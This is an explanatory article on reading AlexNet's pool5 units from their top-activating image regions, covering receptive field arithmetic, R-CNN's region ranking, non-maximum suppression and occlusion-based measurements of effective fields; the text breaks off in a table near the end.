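# Reading pooled convolutional units from the image regions that activate them

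## Pooled units and how much of the image they see

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mostly on images, that slides small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. The filters are stacked in layers, and each layer after the first filters the responses of the layer before it. One of the late layers usually contains a few hundred *units*, each a single filter whose responses have been thinned out by a step called pooling. To find out what a unit has learned, researchers commonly collect the pieces of images to which it responds most and look at what they have in common.

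Much of the early work of this kind used AlexNet, a network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs to sort images into 1,000 categories (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*). A variant of it won the 2012 ImageNet recognition contest, with the right label missing from its five best guesses on 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The layer of interest is pool5, the pooled output of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, which has 256 units on a 6 × 6 grid.

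In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) built AlexNet into an object detector called R-CNN. Some of the pool5 units they looked at appeared to respond to people or text, and others to dot arrays or specular reflections (the highlights on shiny surfaces). How much of a unit's meaning we can infer from the regions that activate it depends first on how much of the image the unit can respond to.

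### Filters, rectification and units

A filter is a small grid of numbers called weights. For example, a 3 × 3 filter might have −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. The filter multiplies each weight by the brightness beneath it in a 3 × 3 patch of a grey image, then adds up the nine products. A patch that is dark on the left (brightness 10) and bright on the right (brightness 200) gives a total of 3 × (200 − 10) = 570. Swapping the two sides gives −570, and an evenly lit patch gives 0. The total measures how closely the patch resembles a vertical edge with the dark side on the left. In a real network, the filter also adds a constant, called the bias, to the total.

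Convolution computes the same weighted sum at each position as the filter moves across the input. Krizhevsky and colleagues explain in their talk slides that every neuron in a convolutional layer applies the same local, linear filter to its own part of the input. The results, arranged by position in the input, form the filter's activation map. AlexNet therefore uses each filter's weights across the whole image and has no special filter for edges in the top left corner.

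The stride is the distance the filter moves between one sum and the next. In an example from Georgia Tech lecture slides, a 3 × 3 filter with a stride of 1 fits into a 7 × 7 image at 5 × 5 positions, so the output is 5 × 5. Adding a one-pixel border of zeros around the image (padding) makes the output 7 × 7, the same size as the image. In general, an input n positions wide gives an output (n + 2 × padding − kernel) / stride + 1 positions wide, where padding is the width of the border and kernel is the width of the filter.

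Photographs have three colour values per pixel, so a first-layer filter in AlexNet has an 11 × 11 grid of weights for each of red, green and blue, or 363 weights in all. The layer has 96 such filters and moves them 4 pixels at a time. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, attributes the large filters and steps to the size of the images, which are eight times as wide as 28-pixel thumbnails.

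From the second layer on, a filter reads activation maps in place of colours and has one sheet of weights for every map it reads. A filter in conv5, the fifth convolutional layer, measures 3 × 3 × 192, so it has 1,728 weights. (Conv4 has 384 maps. A conv5 filter reads only half of them because Krizhevsky and colleagues had to spread the network over two graphics cards with 3 GB of memory each, and in some layers they let a filter read only the maps on its own card.)

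Each sum then goes through rectification, f(x) = max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Krizhevsky and colleagues chose it because it speeds up training. In a test on a small four-layer network, they reached a training error of 25% six times as fast with rectification as with the older tanh function. Rectification also makes the edge filter give 0 for both the evenly lit patch and the reversed edge. A zero activation therefore shows that the unit did not respond, but not whether the patch fell just short of the pattern or was its exact opposite.

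The filters are learned during training rather than designed. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe the usual procedure. A loss function compares the network's prediction with the true label of each training image, back-propagation computes how the loss would change with each weight, and gradient descent shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The labels name only the category of the whole image. If a unit ends up responding to text, presumably text helped to distinguish some categories, but nobody labelled that unit "text".

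A *unit* is one filter applied at every position, and its *activation* is the number it outputs at one position for one image. "The unit at position (y, x)" means the output in row y and column x of the grid, counting from 0. Papers use these words differently. Krizhevsky and colleagues count a separate neuron for every position, so they give AlexNet 650,000 neurons, although its five convolutional layers contain 1,376 different filters.

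### Max pooling

Max pooling shrinks an activation map by keeping only the largest number in each block. AlexNet uses 3 × 3 blocks spaced 2 positions apart, so neighbouring blocks overlap by one row or column. If the nine activations in a block are 0, 0, 3, 0, 12, 7, 0, 1 and 0, the pooled activation is 12. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that, compared with separate 2 × 2 blocks, the overlapping blocks lowered the error on the single best guess by 0.4 percentage points and on the best five by 0.3.

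Pooling has no weights and never mixes one unit with another, so a pool5 unit is the corresponding conv5 unit with a coarser map, reduced from 13 × 13 positions to 6 × 6. An activation of 12 at position (2, 3) of pool5 means that one of nine conv5 positions gave 12, but only the conv5 map shows which one. A zero in pool5 means that the unit did not respond at any of the nine positions, whereas a zero in conv5 covers only one position.

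### Why the weights stop being readable

A first-layer filter has three grids of weights, one each for red, green and blue, so one can print it as a colour picture 11 pixels wide and see what it matches. These filters detect edges at various angles and pairs of opposed colours. Girshick and colleagues describe them as easy to understand and the later layers as harder.

A conv5 filter's weights are hard to interpret because they apply to the maps of conv4. The filter might have a large positive weight on map 87 and a negative one on map 140, but that is informative only to someone who already knows what conv4 units 87 and 140 respond to. The weights of those units apply in turn to conv3 maps, and the weights of conv3 units apply to conv2 maps. The conv5 filter also can't be printed as a colour image, because conv4 maps don't correspond to colours.

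Rectification and max pooling make it impossible to reduce a conv5 filter to a single template in red, green and blue. If the layers only multiplied and added, one could do this by multiplying the weights through all five layers, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. But the image determines which sums rectification sets to zero and which positions supply the maximum in each pooling block, so the same filter amounts to different templates on different photographs. There are a great many such templates, and one can't tell from the list of weights which of them ordinary photographs produce.

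So researchers experiment by showing the network images and recording which ones activate the unit. To do this, they have to know which part of an image could have produced a given activation.

### Computing the theoretical receptive field

The *theoretical receptive field* of a unit at one position is the set of all input pixels that could affect its activation there. It depends only on the architecture, so training doesn't change it. Its *size* is its width in pixels, and its *spacing* is the number of pixels it shifts between neighbouring positions. In AlexNet, both values are the same vertically and horizontally.

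Suppose both are known for some layer, and the next layer has a kernel k positions wide. Each of its outputs reads k neighbouring positions. The first of these brings its whole field, and each of the other k − 1 extends the covered stretch by one spacing. Moving the kernel by one stride moves everything it reads by that many old spacings. Hence:

- new size = old size + (kernel − 1) × old spacing
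- new spacing = old spacing × stride

A pixel of the input has size 1 and spacing 1, and that is where the calculation starts. For conv1 the size is 1 + 10 × 1 = 11 and the spacing 1 × 4 = 4. For pool1 the size is 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 and the spacing 4 × 2 = 8. For conv2 the size is 19 + 4 × 8 = 51, and with a stride of 1 the spacing stays at 8. The remaining layers go the same way:

| Layer | Units | Grid | Kernel | Stride | Padding | Field size (pixels) | Spacing (pixels) |
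|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 55 × 55 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| pool1 | 96 | 27 × 27 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 19 | 8 |
| conv2 | 256 | 27 × 27 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 51 | 8 |
| pool2 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 67 | 16 |
| conv3 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 99 | 16 |
| conv4 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 131 | 16 |
| conv5 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 163 | 16 |
| pool5 | 256 | 6 × 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 195 | 32 |

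Rectification has no row because it works on one number at a time, which amounts to a kernel of 1. The normalisation step that AlexNet applies after its first two convolutional layers has no row either. It divides each activation by a quantity computed from a few other units at the same position, so it cannot widen the receptive field.

The grid sizes assume an input 227 pixels wide, the width R-CNN uses. Krizhevsky and colleagues give 224 in their paper, but an 11-pixel kernel with a stride of 4 and no padding does not fit evenly into that width. At 227 pixels, it has exactly 55 positions.

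The results agree with published figures. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) lists theoretical sizes of 19, 67, 99, 131 and 195 pixels for pool1, pool2, conv3, conv4 and pool5, and Girshick and colleagues give 195 pixels and a spacing of 32 for pool5. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives a single formula that solves the recursion. The size is 1 plus the sum, over all layers, of (kernel − 1) times the product of the strides of the earlier layers. For pool5 this gives 1 + 10 + 8 + 32 + 16 + 32 + 32 + 32 + 32 = 195.

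Two thirds of the field's width (128 pixels) comes from the last four layers, whose kernels are only 3 positions wide. A kernel of 3 adds 2 pixels when its inputs lie one pixel apart, and 32 when they lie 16 apart. AlexNet's late fields are large mainly because the strides in its early layers space the later layers' inputs 16 pixels apart.

Araujo and colleagues run their recursion the other way, from the output back to the image, which shows how much of each layer one activation depends on. A pool5 activation depends on 3 × 3 positions in conv5, 5 × 5 in conv4, 7 × 7 in conv3, 9 × 9 in pool2, 19 × 19 in conv2, 23 × 23 in pool1 and 47 × 47 in conv1, and therefore on 195 × 195 pixels of the image.

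The last step, from 163 to 195 pixels, differs a little from the others because pooling copies the largest of the nine conv5 activations in a block. That activation depends only on its own 163-pixel field. Pixels outside that field matter only because changing them could make the activation at another position the largest.

### The six positions and the edge of the image

Locating a field on the image requires the padding as well as the field's size, because each padded layer starts its first sum slightly outside the map it reads. Conv2 starts 2 positions outside at a spacing of 8 pixels, which adds 16 pixels. Conv3, conv4 and conv5 each start 1 position outside at a spacing of 16 pixels, which adds another 48. The first pool5 field therefore starts 64 pixels outside the image, the figure that Araujo and colleagues also report for a 2014 version of AlexNet. The field of position i (from 0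 to 5) starts at pixel 32 × i − 64 and ends 194 pixels further on. The image runs from pixel 0 to pixel 226.

| Position | Field on paper | Centre | Part inside the image | Width inside the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −64 to 130 | 33 | 0 to 130 | 131 |
| 1 | −32 to 162 | 65 | 0 to 162 | 163 |
| 2 | 0 to 194 | 97 | 0 to 194 | 195 |
| 3 | 32 to 226 | 129 | 32 to 226 | 195 |
| 4 | 64 to 258 | 161 | 64 to 226 | 163 |
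| 5 | 96 to 290 | 193 | 96 to 226 | 131 |

Along each axis, only the two middle positions cover the full 195 pixels, and the outermost cover 131. The difference is larger in two dimensions. Four of the 36 positions cover 195 × 195 pixels, or 74% of the image, while the four corner positions cover 131 × 131, or 33%. Girshick and colleagues describe the central view as "nearly global" and the view near the edge as clipped.

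A unit's receptive field sets a hard limit on which pixels can affect its activation, so it can rule out some explanations of that activation. Suppose a unit has a high activation at position (0, 0) for a photograph with a dog's face in the lower right corner, below and to the right of pixel 130. The face cannot have contributed to that activation, however the unit responds at other positions. At a central position, the limit excludes much less of the image. Neighbouring fields also overlap heavily, and two positions side by side share 163 of their 195 pixels of width. A strong response at position (2, 3) and a weak one at (2, 2) therefore do not show that the cause lies in the strip that only (2, 3) covers, because it may lie inside both fields and match the filters better at one position. Girshick and colleagues considered precise localisation with such large fields and wide spacings an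 open technical problem, and gave this as a reason for not sliding their network over the image to find objects.

R-CNN starts from region proposals, which are rectangles that a segmentation algorithm suggests because they may contain an object. It stretches each proposal to fit a crop of 227 × 227 pixels, and the receptive field is measured in pixels of this crop. The crop includes 16 pixels of surroundings on every side, so the proposal itself fills the middle 195 pixels, which is also the width of the field. R-CNN would enlarge a proposal 39 pixels wide and 78 tall five times across and two and a half times down. The field at a central position would then cover a patch of the original photograph the same size as the proposal, though shifted slightly to one side. A field of 195 pixels may therefore cover a whole bus or only a shirt button, depending on the proposal.

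The full output of pool5 for one crop is 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers. The 36 numbers for each unit come from the same 1,728 weights and the same bias, applied at different places, so there are only 256 different functions to interpret, or 256 "functionally unique" units, as Girshick and colleagues call them. If a unit responds to a red blob in the middle of the crop, moving the blob 32 pixels to the left moves the same response one position to the left in the unit's 6 × 6 grid.

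A pool5 unit computes the same function at all 36 positions, but at 32 of them its field reaches into the padding, where the filter gets zeros instead of the activations it would get at a central position. A pattern that needs its surroundings may therefore give a weaker response at the border than in the middle. Position also matters in the next layer, fc6, which has a separate weight for each of the 9,216 pool5 values and can treat a face at the top of the crop differently from a face at the bottom.

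The theoretical field is a generous upper bound on how much of the image affects a unit. Araujo and colleagues point out that pixels near the field's centre carry more weight than those near its rim because they have more paths through the network to the output. Zhou and colleagues measured fields only about 70 pixels wide for pool5 in trained networks of AlexNet's design. At that size the clipping hardly matters, because a field centred on pixel 33 extends only 2 pixels past the edge of the image.

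In later architectures, the bound excludes almost none of the image. Araujo and colleagues compute receptive fields of 212 pixels for VGG-16, 483 for the 50-layer ResNet and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2, and they note that the field usually covers the entire input in the newest networks they survey. In those networks, the calculation can no longer rule out any pixel, but it still gives the centre and the spacing of the positions, which helps place an activation on the image.

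### Scores for overlap and for detection

Several measures from object detection can be used to check a unit against labelled images. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two squares of 100 × 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by half its width, share 5,000 of the 15,000 pixels they cover, so their IoU is 0.33. Precision is the share of a unit's responses that are to the named thing, and recall is the share of the named things to which it responds. Suppose a set of images contains four dogs, and a unit's six strongest responses are, in order, to a dog, a dog, a cushion, a dog, a shadow and a dog. After the first two responses, precision is 100% and recall is 50%. After all six, precision is 67% and recall is 100%. Average precision (AP) averages precision over all levels of recall, so it scores the whole ranking. In this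 example, AP is the mean of the precision at each new dog (1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/6), or 0.85. The mean of AP over several classes is mAP. On the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC 2010, a standard detection benchmark, R-CNN had a mAP of 53.7%, with an AP of 71.8% for aeroplanes and 27.9% for chairs.

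## Collecting the regions that activate a unit most

To see what a pool5 unit responds to, Girshick and colleagues use it as an object detector. A dog detector takes a rectangle of an image and gives it a score for how much it looks like a dog. A unit's activation is also a score for a rectangle, so one can rank rectangles by it without knowing in advance what the unit detects. The procedure has five steps:

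1. Pick one unit at one position of the 6 × 6 grid.
2. Compute its activation for about 10 million region proposals.
3. Sort the proposals from the highest activation to the lowest.
4. Drop near-duplicates, meaning proposals that overlap heavily with a higher-ranked one.
5. Display the top 16 or 24 of those that remain.

### Region proposals and warping

The proposals come from the 4,952 test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, an older edition of the detection benchmark. A segmentation algorithm called selective search groups neighbouring pixels that look alike, repeatedly merges the groups into larger ones, and draws a rectangle around each. This gives about 2,000 rectangles per photograph, or roughly 10 million overall. The algorithm uses no object categories, but for about 98% of the labelled objects in PASCAL photographs, at least one proposal has an IoU of 0.5 or more with the object's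 box.

Girshick and colleagues use the term "warping" for stretching each proposal to the size of the crop. Where the 16 pixels of context extend past the edge of the photograph, R-CNN fills the gap with the image mean, which becomes zero when the mean is subtracted from the crop. In pilot experiments, they also tried placing each proposal in the tightest square around it and scaling both sides equally. Warping with 16 pixels of context beat the alternatives by 3 to 5 points of mAP. That is a good reason to use warping for detection, but it makes the regions harder to read because tall objects look squat.

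The displayed units come from an AlexNet trained further (fine-tuned) on the VOC 2007 training and validation photographs, which have labelled boxes for 20 classes, including people and dogs. The units therefore differ slightly from those of the original AlexNet. Fine-tuning raised the mAP of detectors that use only pool5 from 44.2% to 47.3%, a smaller gain than the rise from 44.7% to 54.2% for fc7, two layers later. Girshick and colleagues take this as a sign that the pool5 features were already general. Almost all the test photographs were new to the network. A search of ImageNet, the source of AlexNet's original training images, found near-duplicates of 38 of the 4,952 test photographs, or 0.8%.

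Nearly all of the computing time goes into running the network on the proposals. Girshick and colleagues report 13 seconds per photograph on a graphics card, or about 18 hours for the whole test set. The file *rcnn_cache_pool5_features.m* in the public R-CNN code (Girshick, 2014) saves all 9,216 pool5 activations of every proposal to disk, so ranking the proposals for another unit requires only another sort. At four bytes per number, the activations for 10 million proposals would take up about 370 GB, but they compress well because many are zero.

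### Non-maximum suppression

Dozens of the 2,000 proposals in a photograph may enclose the same person, each shifted by a few pixels. Their activations tend to be similar, so the top 16 regions could all show one person. Non-maximum suppression, a standard step in object detection, prevents this by going down the ranking and discarding any region whose IoU with an already kept region from the same photograph exceeds a threshold.

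Here are five invented boxes in one photograph, with coordinates in pixels and a threshold of 0.3:

| Box | Horizontal extent | Vertical extent | Activation | IoU with A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 | 50 | | stays |
| B | 20 to 120 | 0 to 100 | 47 | 0.67 | goes |
| C | 60 to 160 | 0 to 100 | 41 | 0.25 | stays |
| D | 0 to 60 | 0 to 60 | 38 | 0.36 | goes |
| E | 300 to 400 | 0 to 100 | 30 | 0 | stays |

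Box A has the highest activation, so it stays. Box B shares 8,000 pixels with A out of the 12,000 that the two cover together, so their IoU is 0.67, well over the threshold, and B is removed. Box C overlaps more with B (0.43) than with A, but it stays because B is already gone and only boxes that stay can remove others. Box D lies entirely inside A and fills 36% of it, so their IoU is 0.36, which is just enough for D to be removed.

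With a threshold of 0.5, D would stay too, and the display might show the same detail twice, once in A and once enlarged in D. With a threshold of 0.2, suppression would remove C, even if it contained a second person standing next to the first. Girshick and colleagues give no threshold for their unit figures, and for detection they say only that the threshold is learned. Suppression compares regions only within the same photograph, so a unit's top regions can include the same object in two nearly identical shots. They can also include several separate parts of one photograph.

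### From the crop back to the photograph

Girshick and colleagues draw the unit's receptive field on each displayed region as a white rectangle. To find the same area in the original photograph, one has to undo the warping. The proposal fills the middle 195 by 195 pixels of the crop, so the warping scales it horizontally by 195 divided by its original width and vertically by 195 divided by its original height.

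A proposal 100 pixels wide and 300 high is scaled by 1.95 horizontally and 0.65 vertically. A central field therefore covers about 100 × 300 pixels of the photograph, and a clipped corner field about 67 × 202. The unequal scaling makes everything in this crop three times as wide, relative to its height, as it is in the photograph. A unit that responds to a football in this crop is therefore responding to an ellipse three times as wide as it is high.

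The field's location in the photograph can be calculated from the same numbers. Pixel x of the crop corresponds to pixel left + (x − 16) × width / 195 of the photograph, where left is the proposal's left edge. In column 2 of the grid, the field starts at crop pixel 0, which is 8 pixels to the left of this proposal's left edge. In column 3, it starts 8 pixels to the right of that edge. The corresponding vertical shifts are 25 pixels up and 25 pixels down.

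### The units in the R-CNN figures

The main figure shows six units with 16 regions each, and an appendix adds 20 units with 24 regions each. In the conference version of the paper, Girshick and colleagues print the 16 activations for each of the six units, on a scale where the highest is 1.0. They describe every row except the fifth by number. They also mention triangular structures, which by elimination belong to the fifth row.

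| Row | Pattern in the regions | Activation of 2nd region | Activation of 16th region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Dog faces and dot arrays | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | Red blobs | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | Text | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 5 | Triangular structures with windows | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 6 | Specular reflections | 0.9 | 0.7 |

In the people row, the 16th region still has an activation of 0.9. Many regions beyond the 16 shown probably activate this unit about as strongly, since people are common in VOC photographs. The red-blob unit's activation falls to 0.8 at the second region and to 0.6 by the end of the row.

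Girshick and colleagues chose the six units as representative examples of what the network learns, so we can't use the figure to estimate how common each kind of unit is. In the caption, they describe two of the six as aligned to concepts (people and text), but we can't infer from this that a third of pool5's 256 units are. Even with the appendix, the figures cover at most 26 of the 256.

The authors also decided against averaging a unit's top regions into one picture, because they wanted to see the different patterns that activate it. The unit in the second row, for example, responds to both dog faces and dot arrays. If a pixel has a brightness of 20 in a dog's face and 220 in a dot array, the average is 120, which is right for neither. Averaging all 16 regions would produce a grey smear that hides both patterns. Separate regions also show the unit's invariances, the changes in the input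 that leave its activation high. If the top regions for people include both close-ups and distant figures, the unit evidently tolerates that difference, whereas an average would only be blurrier.

### Proposals, patches or whole images

Outside object detection, researchers more often start from whole photographs. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus ran their network on the ImageNet validation photographs, took the nine highest activations of each unit, and cut out the patch that produced each one. Their figure is better evidence of what a typical unit responds to than the R-CNN figure, because they picked its units at random.

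The two sources of regions can give different results for the same unit. A face appears at only one size in a whole photograph, but region proposals show it at many sizes, from a tight rectangle around the eyes to one around the whole person, and the size that activates the unit most ranks highest. Proposals can therefore reveal a response to something that is usually too small in whole photographs to activate the unit. They are also more likely to contain things with a clear outline, since they come from a segmentation algorithm, so a unit for fog or out-of-focus backgrounds might be harder to recognise from them.

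Neither kind of region shows which of its parts activates the unit. Zeiler and Fergus describe a unit in their fifth layer whose nine patches appear to have little in common. They had to project the activations back to pixels to find that the unit responds to the grass behind the objects. People tend to look at the object in a picture first, and proposals probably make this worse because they centre on objects.

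Recent papers deal with this problem in several ways. Many of them rank the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Top images can be collected for a feature just as for a unit. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes early-layer features that are active in only a few small patches of an image, sometimes just one. The whole image is uninformative for these features, so the paper shows the top patches instead. *NeuronEye* (2026) also shows top patches, with the regions that don't activate the feature masked out.

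*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) keeps the whole image and places a copy beside it with an overlay that is redder where the activation is higher. In one variant, each top image comes with an image that activates the feature only weakly. This helps to rule out coincidences. If the top images and the weakly activating ones all show grass, grass is unlikely to be the cause. Another variant adds two reconstructions of the image, one with the feature's activation reduced and one with it increased, so the reader can look for what changes.

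### A fixed position, the best position or an average

R-CNN ranks proposals by a unit's activation at one fixed position, and the paper's appendix labels each unit with its row, column and channel. Suppose a channel's activation for proposal P is 3 at position (2, 2) and 20 at position (4, 5), while for proposal Q it is 9 at (2, 2) and lower everywhere else. Ranking by the activation at (2, 2) puts Q first, but ranking by the highest activation at any position puts P first.

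Fixing the position loses less than this example suggests, because with 2,000 overlapping proposals per photograph, another crop will often bring the pattern in P to position (2, 2). It also puts the field in the same place in every displayed crop, which makes the regions easy to compare. With only one crop per photograph, most occurrences of a pattern would fall outside the chosen position's field or near its edge, so searching all positions makes more sense.

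Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, collected these regions for units in the last two stages of a 50-layer ResNet. For each unit they took the 50 highest activations over all images and positions, and cropped a patch the size of the receptive field around each. Their definition allows neighbouring positions in the same image, so the 50 patches may show fewer than 50 different things. Cropping to the receptive field is also awkward in such a deep network, because the theoretical field at the end of the network is 483 pixels wide and their images are 224, so a patch of that size would be the whole image.

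Another option is to average a unit's activations over all positions. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) uses the output of the layer that does this in the same kind of ResNet, which gives one number per unit for each image. Averaging can change the ranking a lot. On a 7 × 7 grid, a single activation of 20 with zeros elsewhere averages about 0.4, while an activation of 1 at all 49 positions averages 1. A photograph full of faint texture would then rank above one with a small, clear example of the pattern, which seems wrong for a unit that detects small objects.

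### How many regions to show

The single strongest region is a poor guide to a unit. Zeiler and Fergus tracked the image that activated each unit most strongly during training, and their visualizations sometimes changed abruptly because a different image had become the strongest.

Showing more regions also makes a rarer pattern more likely to appear. Suppose that one in ten of a unit's strongest responses is to a second pattern, and that these responses are scattered randomly through the ranking. A display of n regions then misses the second pattern with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 39% for nine regions, 19% for 16, 8% for 24 and 0.5% for 50. By this estimate, the R-CNN and Zeiler–Fergus figures could easily miss a second pattern this frequent in some of their units.

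Gupta and Kumar tested how much the number of patches affects their Polysemanticity Index, a score for how clearly a unit's top patches fall into separate, nameable groups. They ranked the units by this score using 50 patches per unit, then repeated the ranking with fewer. The rank correlation with the original was only about 0.21 for 10 patches and 0.42 for 40. The second figure is surprisingly low, because the top 40 patches are all among the top 50. The random baselines in the score may explain part of the disagreement, but I would not judge one unit more mixed than another using only one patch count.

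Collecting more regions doesn't help much with patterns that activate the unit only moderately. If a unit responds to dogs at 20 and to cushions at 12, the cushions appear only after every dog that scores above 12, and a large image set may contain thousands of those. Gupta and Kumar list this among the limitations of their method. One remedy is to include weaker responses. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists patches from bird photographs with activations on a scale from 0 to 10, where values above 5 count as strong. For one feature, patches of sky and of a leaf have an activation of 6, a patch of grass has 5, and two patches of feathers have 3. Showing only the strongest patches could have left out the feathers.

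### How to scale the activations

Girshick and colleagues explain in the appendix that they divide each activation by the highest activation the same channel reaches at any position. This preserves the order of the regions but removes the absolute strength, so the highest normalized activation is 1.0 whether a unit's maximum was 4 or 400.

It also means that one extreme region can set the scale for all the others. If the best region has an activation of 100 and the next thousand lie between 75 and 80, the display shows 1.0 followed by a long series of 0.8s. The drop after the first red blob may only reflect one unusually high activation. A reader can safely compare regions within a row, but 0.7 in the text row and 0.7 in the red-blob row may be very different activations.

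### Which images to search

A pattern that is absent from the image set can't appear among the top regions. If a unit responds most strongly to sheet music but the set contains none, its top regions will show whatever it responds to next most strongly, perhaps window blinds, and it would look like a unit for blinds. In a set of bird photographs, as in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, many features will seem to concern birds or their surroundings.

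New photographs are more useful for finding rare patterns than additional crops of the same ones, so the number of regions can be a misleading measure of how varied a set is. R-CNN's 10 million proposals come from the VOC test set, which has fewer than 5,000 photographs. *Complete or Sparse* uses the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set, each one whole, which gives it 200 times fewer regions but about ten times as many photographs. If a pattern occurs in one photograph out of 10,000, the chance of finding it at least once is about 39% in the VOC test set and over 99% in the ImageNet set.

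Image quality also matters. Gupta and Kumar enlarged the small images in Tiny-ImageNet to 224 × 224 pixels. Enlarging adds no detail, so little in these images may have activated units that respond to fine textures such as fabric or mesh, even where the labels suggest that these materials are present.

One can avoid the dependence on a set by generating an image instead of searching for one. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) calls searching only the training or test images a needless restriction. The method starts from some input x, computes how the unit's activation f(x) would change with each pixel, and shifts the pixels in the direction that increases it:

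x ← x + η ∂f(x)/∂x

Here η is the step size. After many steps, the image should activate the unit strongly, whether or not any photograph resembles it. However, the steps lead only to a local maximum, an image that small changes can't improve, and a different starting image may lead to a different maximum. Zeiler and Fergus object that an earlier version of this method needs a carefully chosen starting image and gives no information about the unit's invariances. Generated images are therefore most useful alongside top regions, as a check for patterns that the image set lacks.

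## Finding the pixels that drive the response

Suppose a pool5 unit activates strongly on a crop showing a dog on a lawn in front of a fence. The unit's 195 × 195 pixel theoretical receptive field contains the dog, some grass and part of the fence, and any of these could be the cause. The field alone doesn't show which of its 38,025 pixels contribute most to the activation.

One way to rank pixels by their effect on a unit's activation is to change parts of the image and measure the activation again. Another is to trace the activation back through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels. Both give an attribution map (or saliency map), a grid the size of the image in which a high value marks a pixel that mattered to the activation.

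### Covering parts of the image

Zhou and colleagues measured the receptive fields of two networks of AlexNet's design, one trained on ImageNet and one trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. Their procedure for each unit was:

1. Find the images that activate the unit most in a set of 200,000.
2. Cover an 11 × 11 square of one image with random pixel values and record how much the activation changes.
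3. Move the square 3 pixels and repeat, until the squares have covered the whole image.
4. Shift the resulting map so that the position that responded is in the centre.
5. Average the shifted maps over the top images.

In an image 227 pixels wide, the square has (227 − 11) / 3 + 1 = 73 possible positions along each axis, or 5,329 in total. Zhou and colleagues report about 5,000.

For example, a unit might have an activation of 40 for a photograph of a dog, and three of the squares might give these results:

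| Square covers | New activation | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nose | 10 | 30 |
| Ear | 32 | 8 |
| Grass | 41 | −1 |

The nose affects this unit's activation most, the ear a little, and the grass hardly at all. The drops from covering each region don't have to add up to 40, because if the unit responded only to a nose and an ear together, covering either one would remove the whole activation.

Centring is necessary because the pattern appears in a different place in each photograph. Suppose the unit responds at position (2, 3) in one photograph. The centre of its field is at row 97 and column 129, and the square over the nose is centred at row 98 and column 119, which is 1 pixel below and 10 pixels to the left. In a second photograph, the unit responds at (3, 2). The field's centre is at row 129 and column 97, and the nose is at row 131 and column 89, which is 2 pixels below and 8 to the left.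 The two noses are 33 rows and 30 columns apart before centring, but only 1 row and 2 columns apart after it.

The separate maps show what the unit used in each photograph, and the average shows how large an area it generally uses. The average may be a little too wide, because noses at slightly different distances from the centre blur into a larger patch. Zhou and colleagues report these widths in pixels, treating each field as a square:

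| Layer | Theoretical | Measured, scene network | Measured, ImageNet network | Share of theoretical area, scene network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 | 88% |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 | 31% |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 | 28% |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 | 21% |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 | 14% |

A pool5 unit therefore uses about a seventh of the area that could affect it. The white rectangles in the R-CNN figures show the theoretical field, so they are probably about seven times as large as the area the unit uses. Zhou and colleagues used the measured fields to cut out the relevant part of each top image before asking people to name the units.

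The pixels are random because a plain grey square would add edges of its own. Convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges, as Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*. In experiments with their software, they found that the colour of the square affected which parts of an image appeared important.

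A year earlier, Zeiler and Fergus had slid a grey square over three photographs and recorded the total activation of the most active unit in layer 5 and the probability of the correct class. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, covering the dog's face lowered both, and the network's prediction changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the unit responded to text on the car, but the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel. In the third photograph, the unit responded to faces, while the probability depended on a dog. An attribution map for the network's prediction can therefore be badly misleading about what activates a unit, even the most active one in its layer.

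### Why the measured field is so small

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked out how much influence the central pixels of a field gain from their extra paths to the unit. They measured a pixel's impact by its gradient, which is how fast the activation changes as the pixel changes. Their "effective receptive field" is the area where this impact is not negligible, so it corresponds to the measured receptive field. (The term is ambiguous. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses it for every pixel that could possibly influence a unit, which is the theoretical field.)

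The simplest case has one dimension, a stride of 1, no rectification, and kernels 3 positions wide with all weights equal to 1. A pixel's gradient is then the number of paths from it to the unit:

| Layers | Paths from each pixel in the field |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
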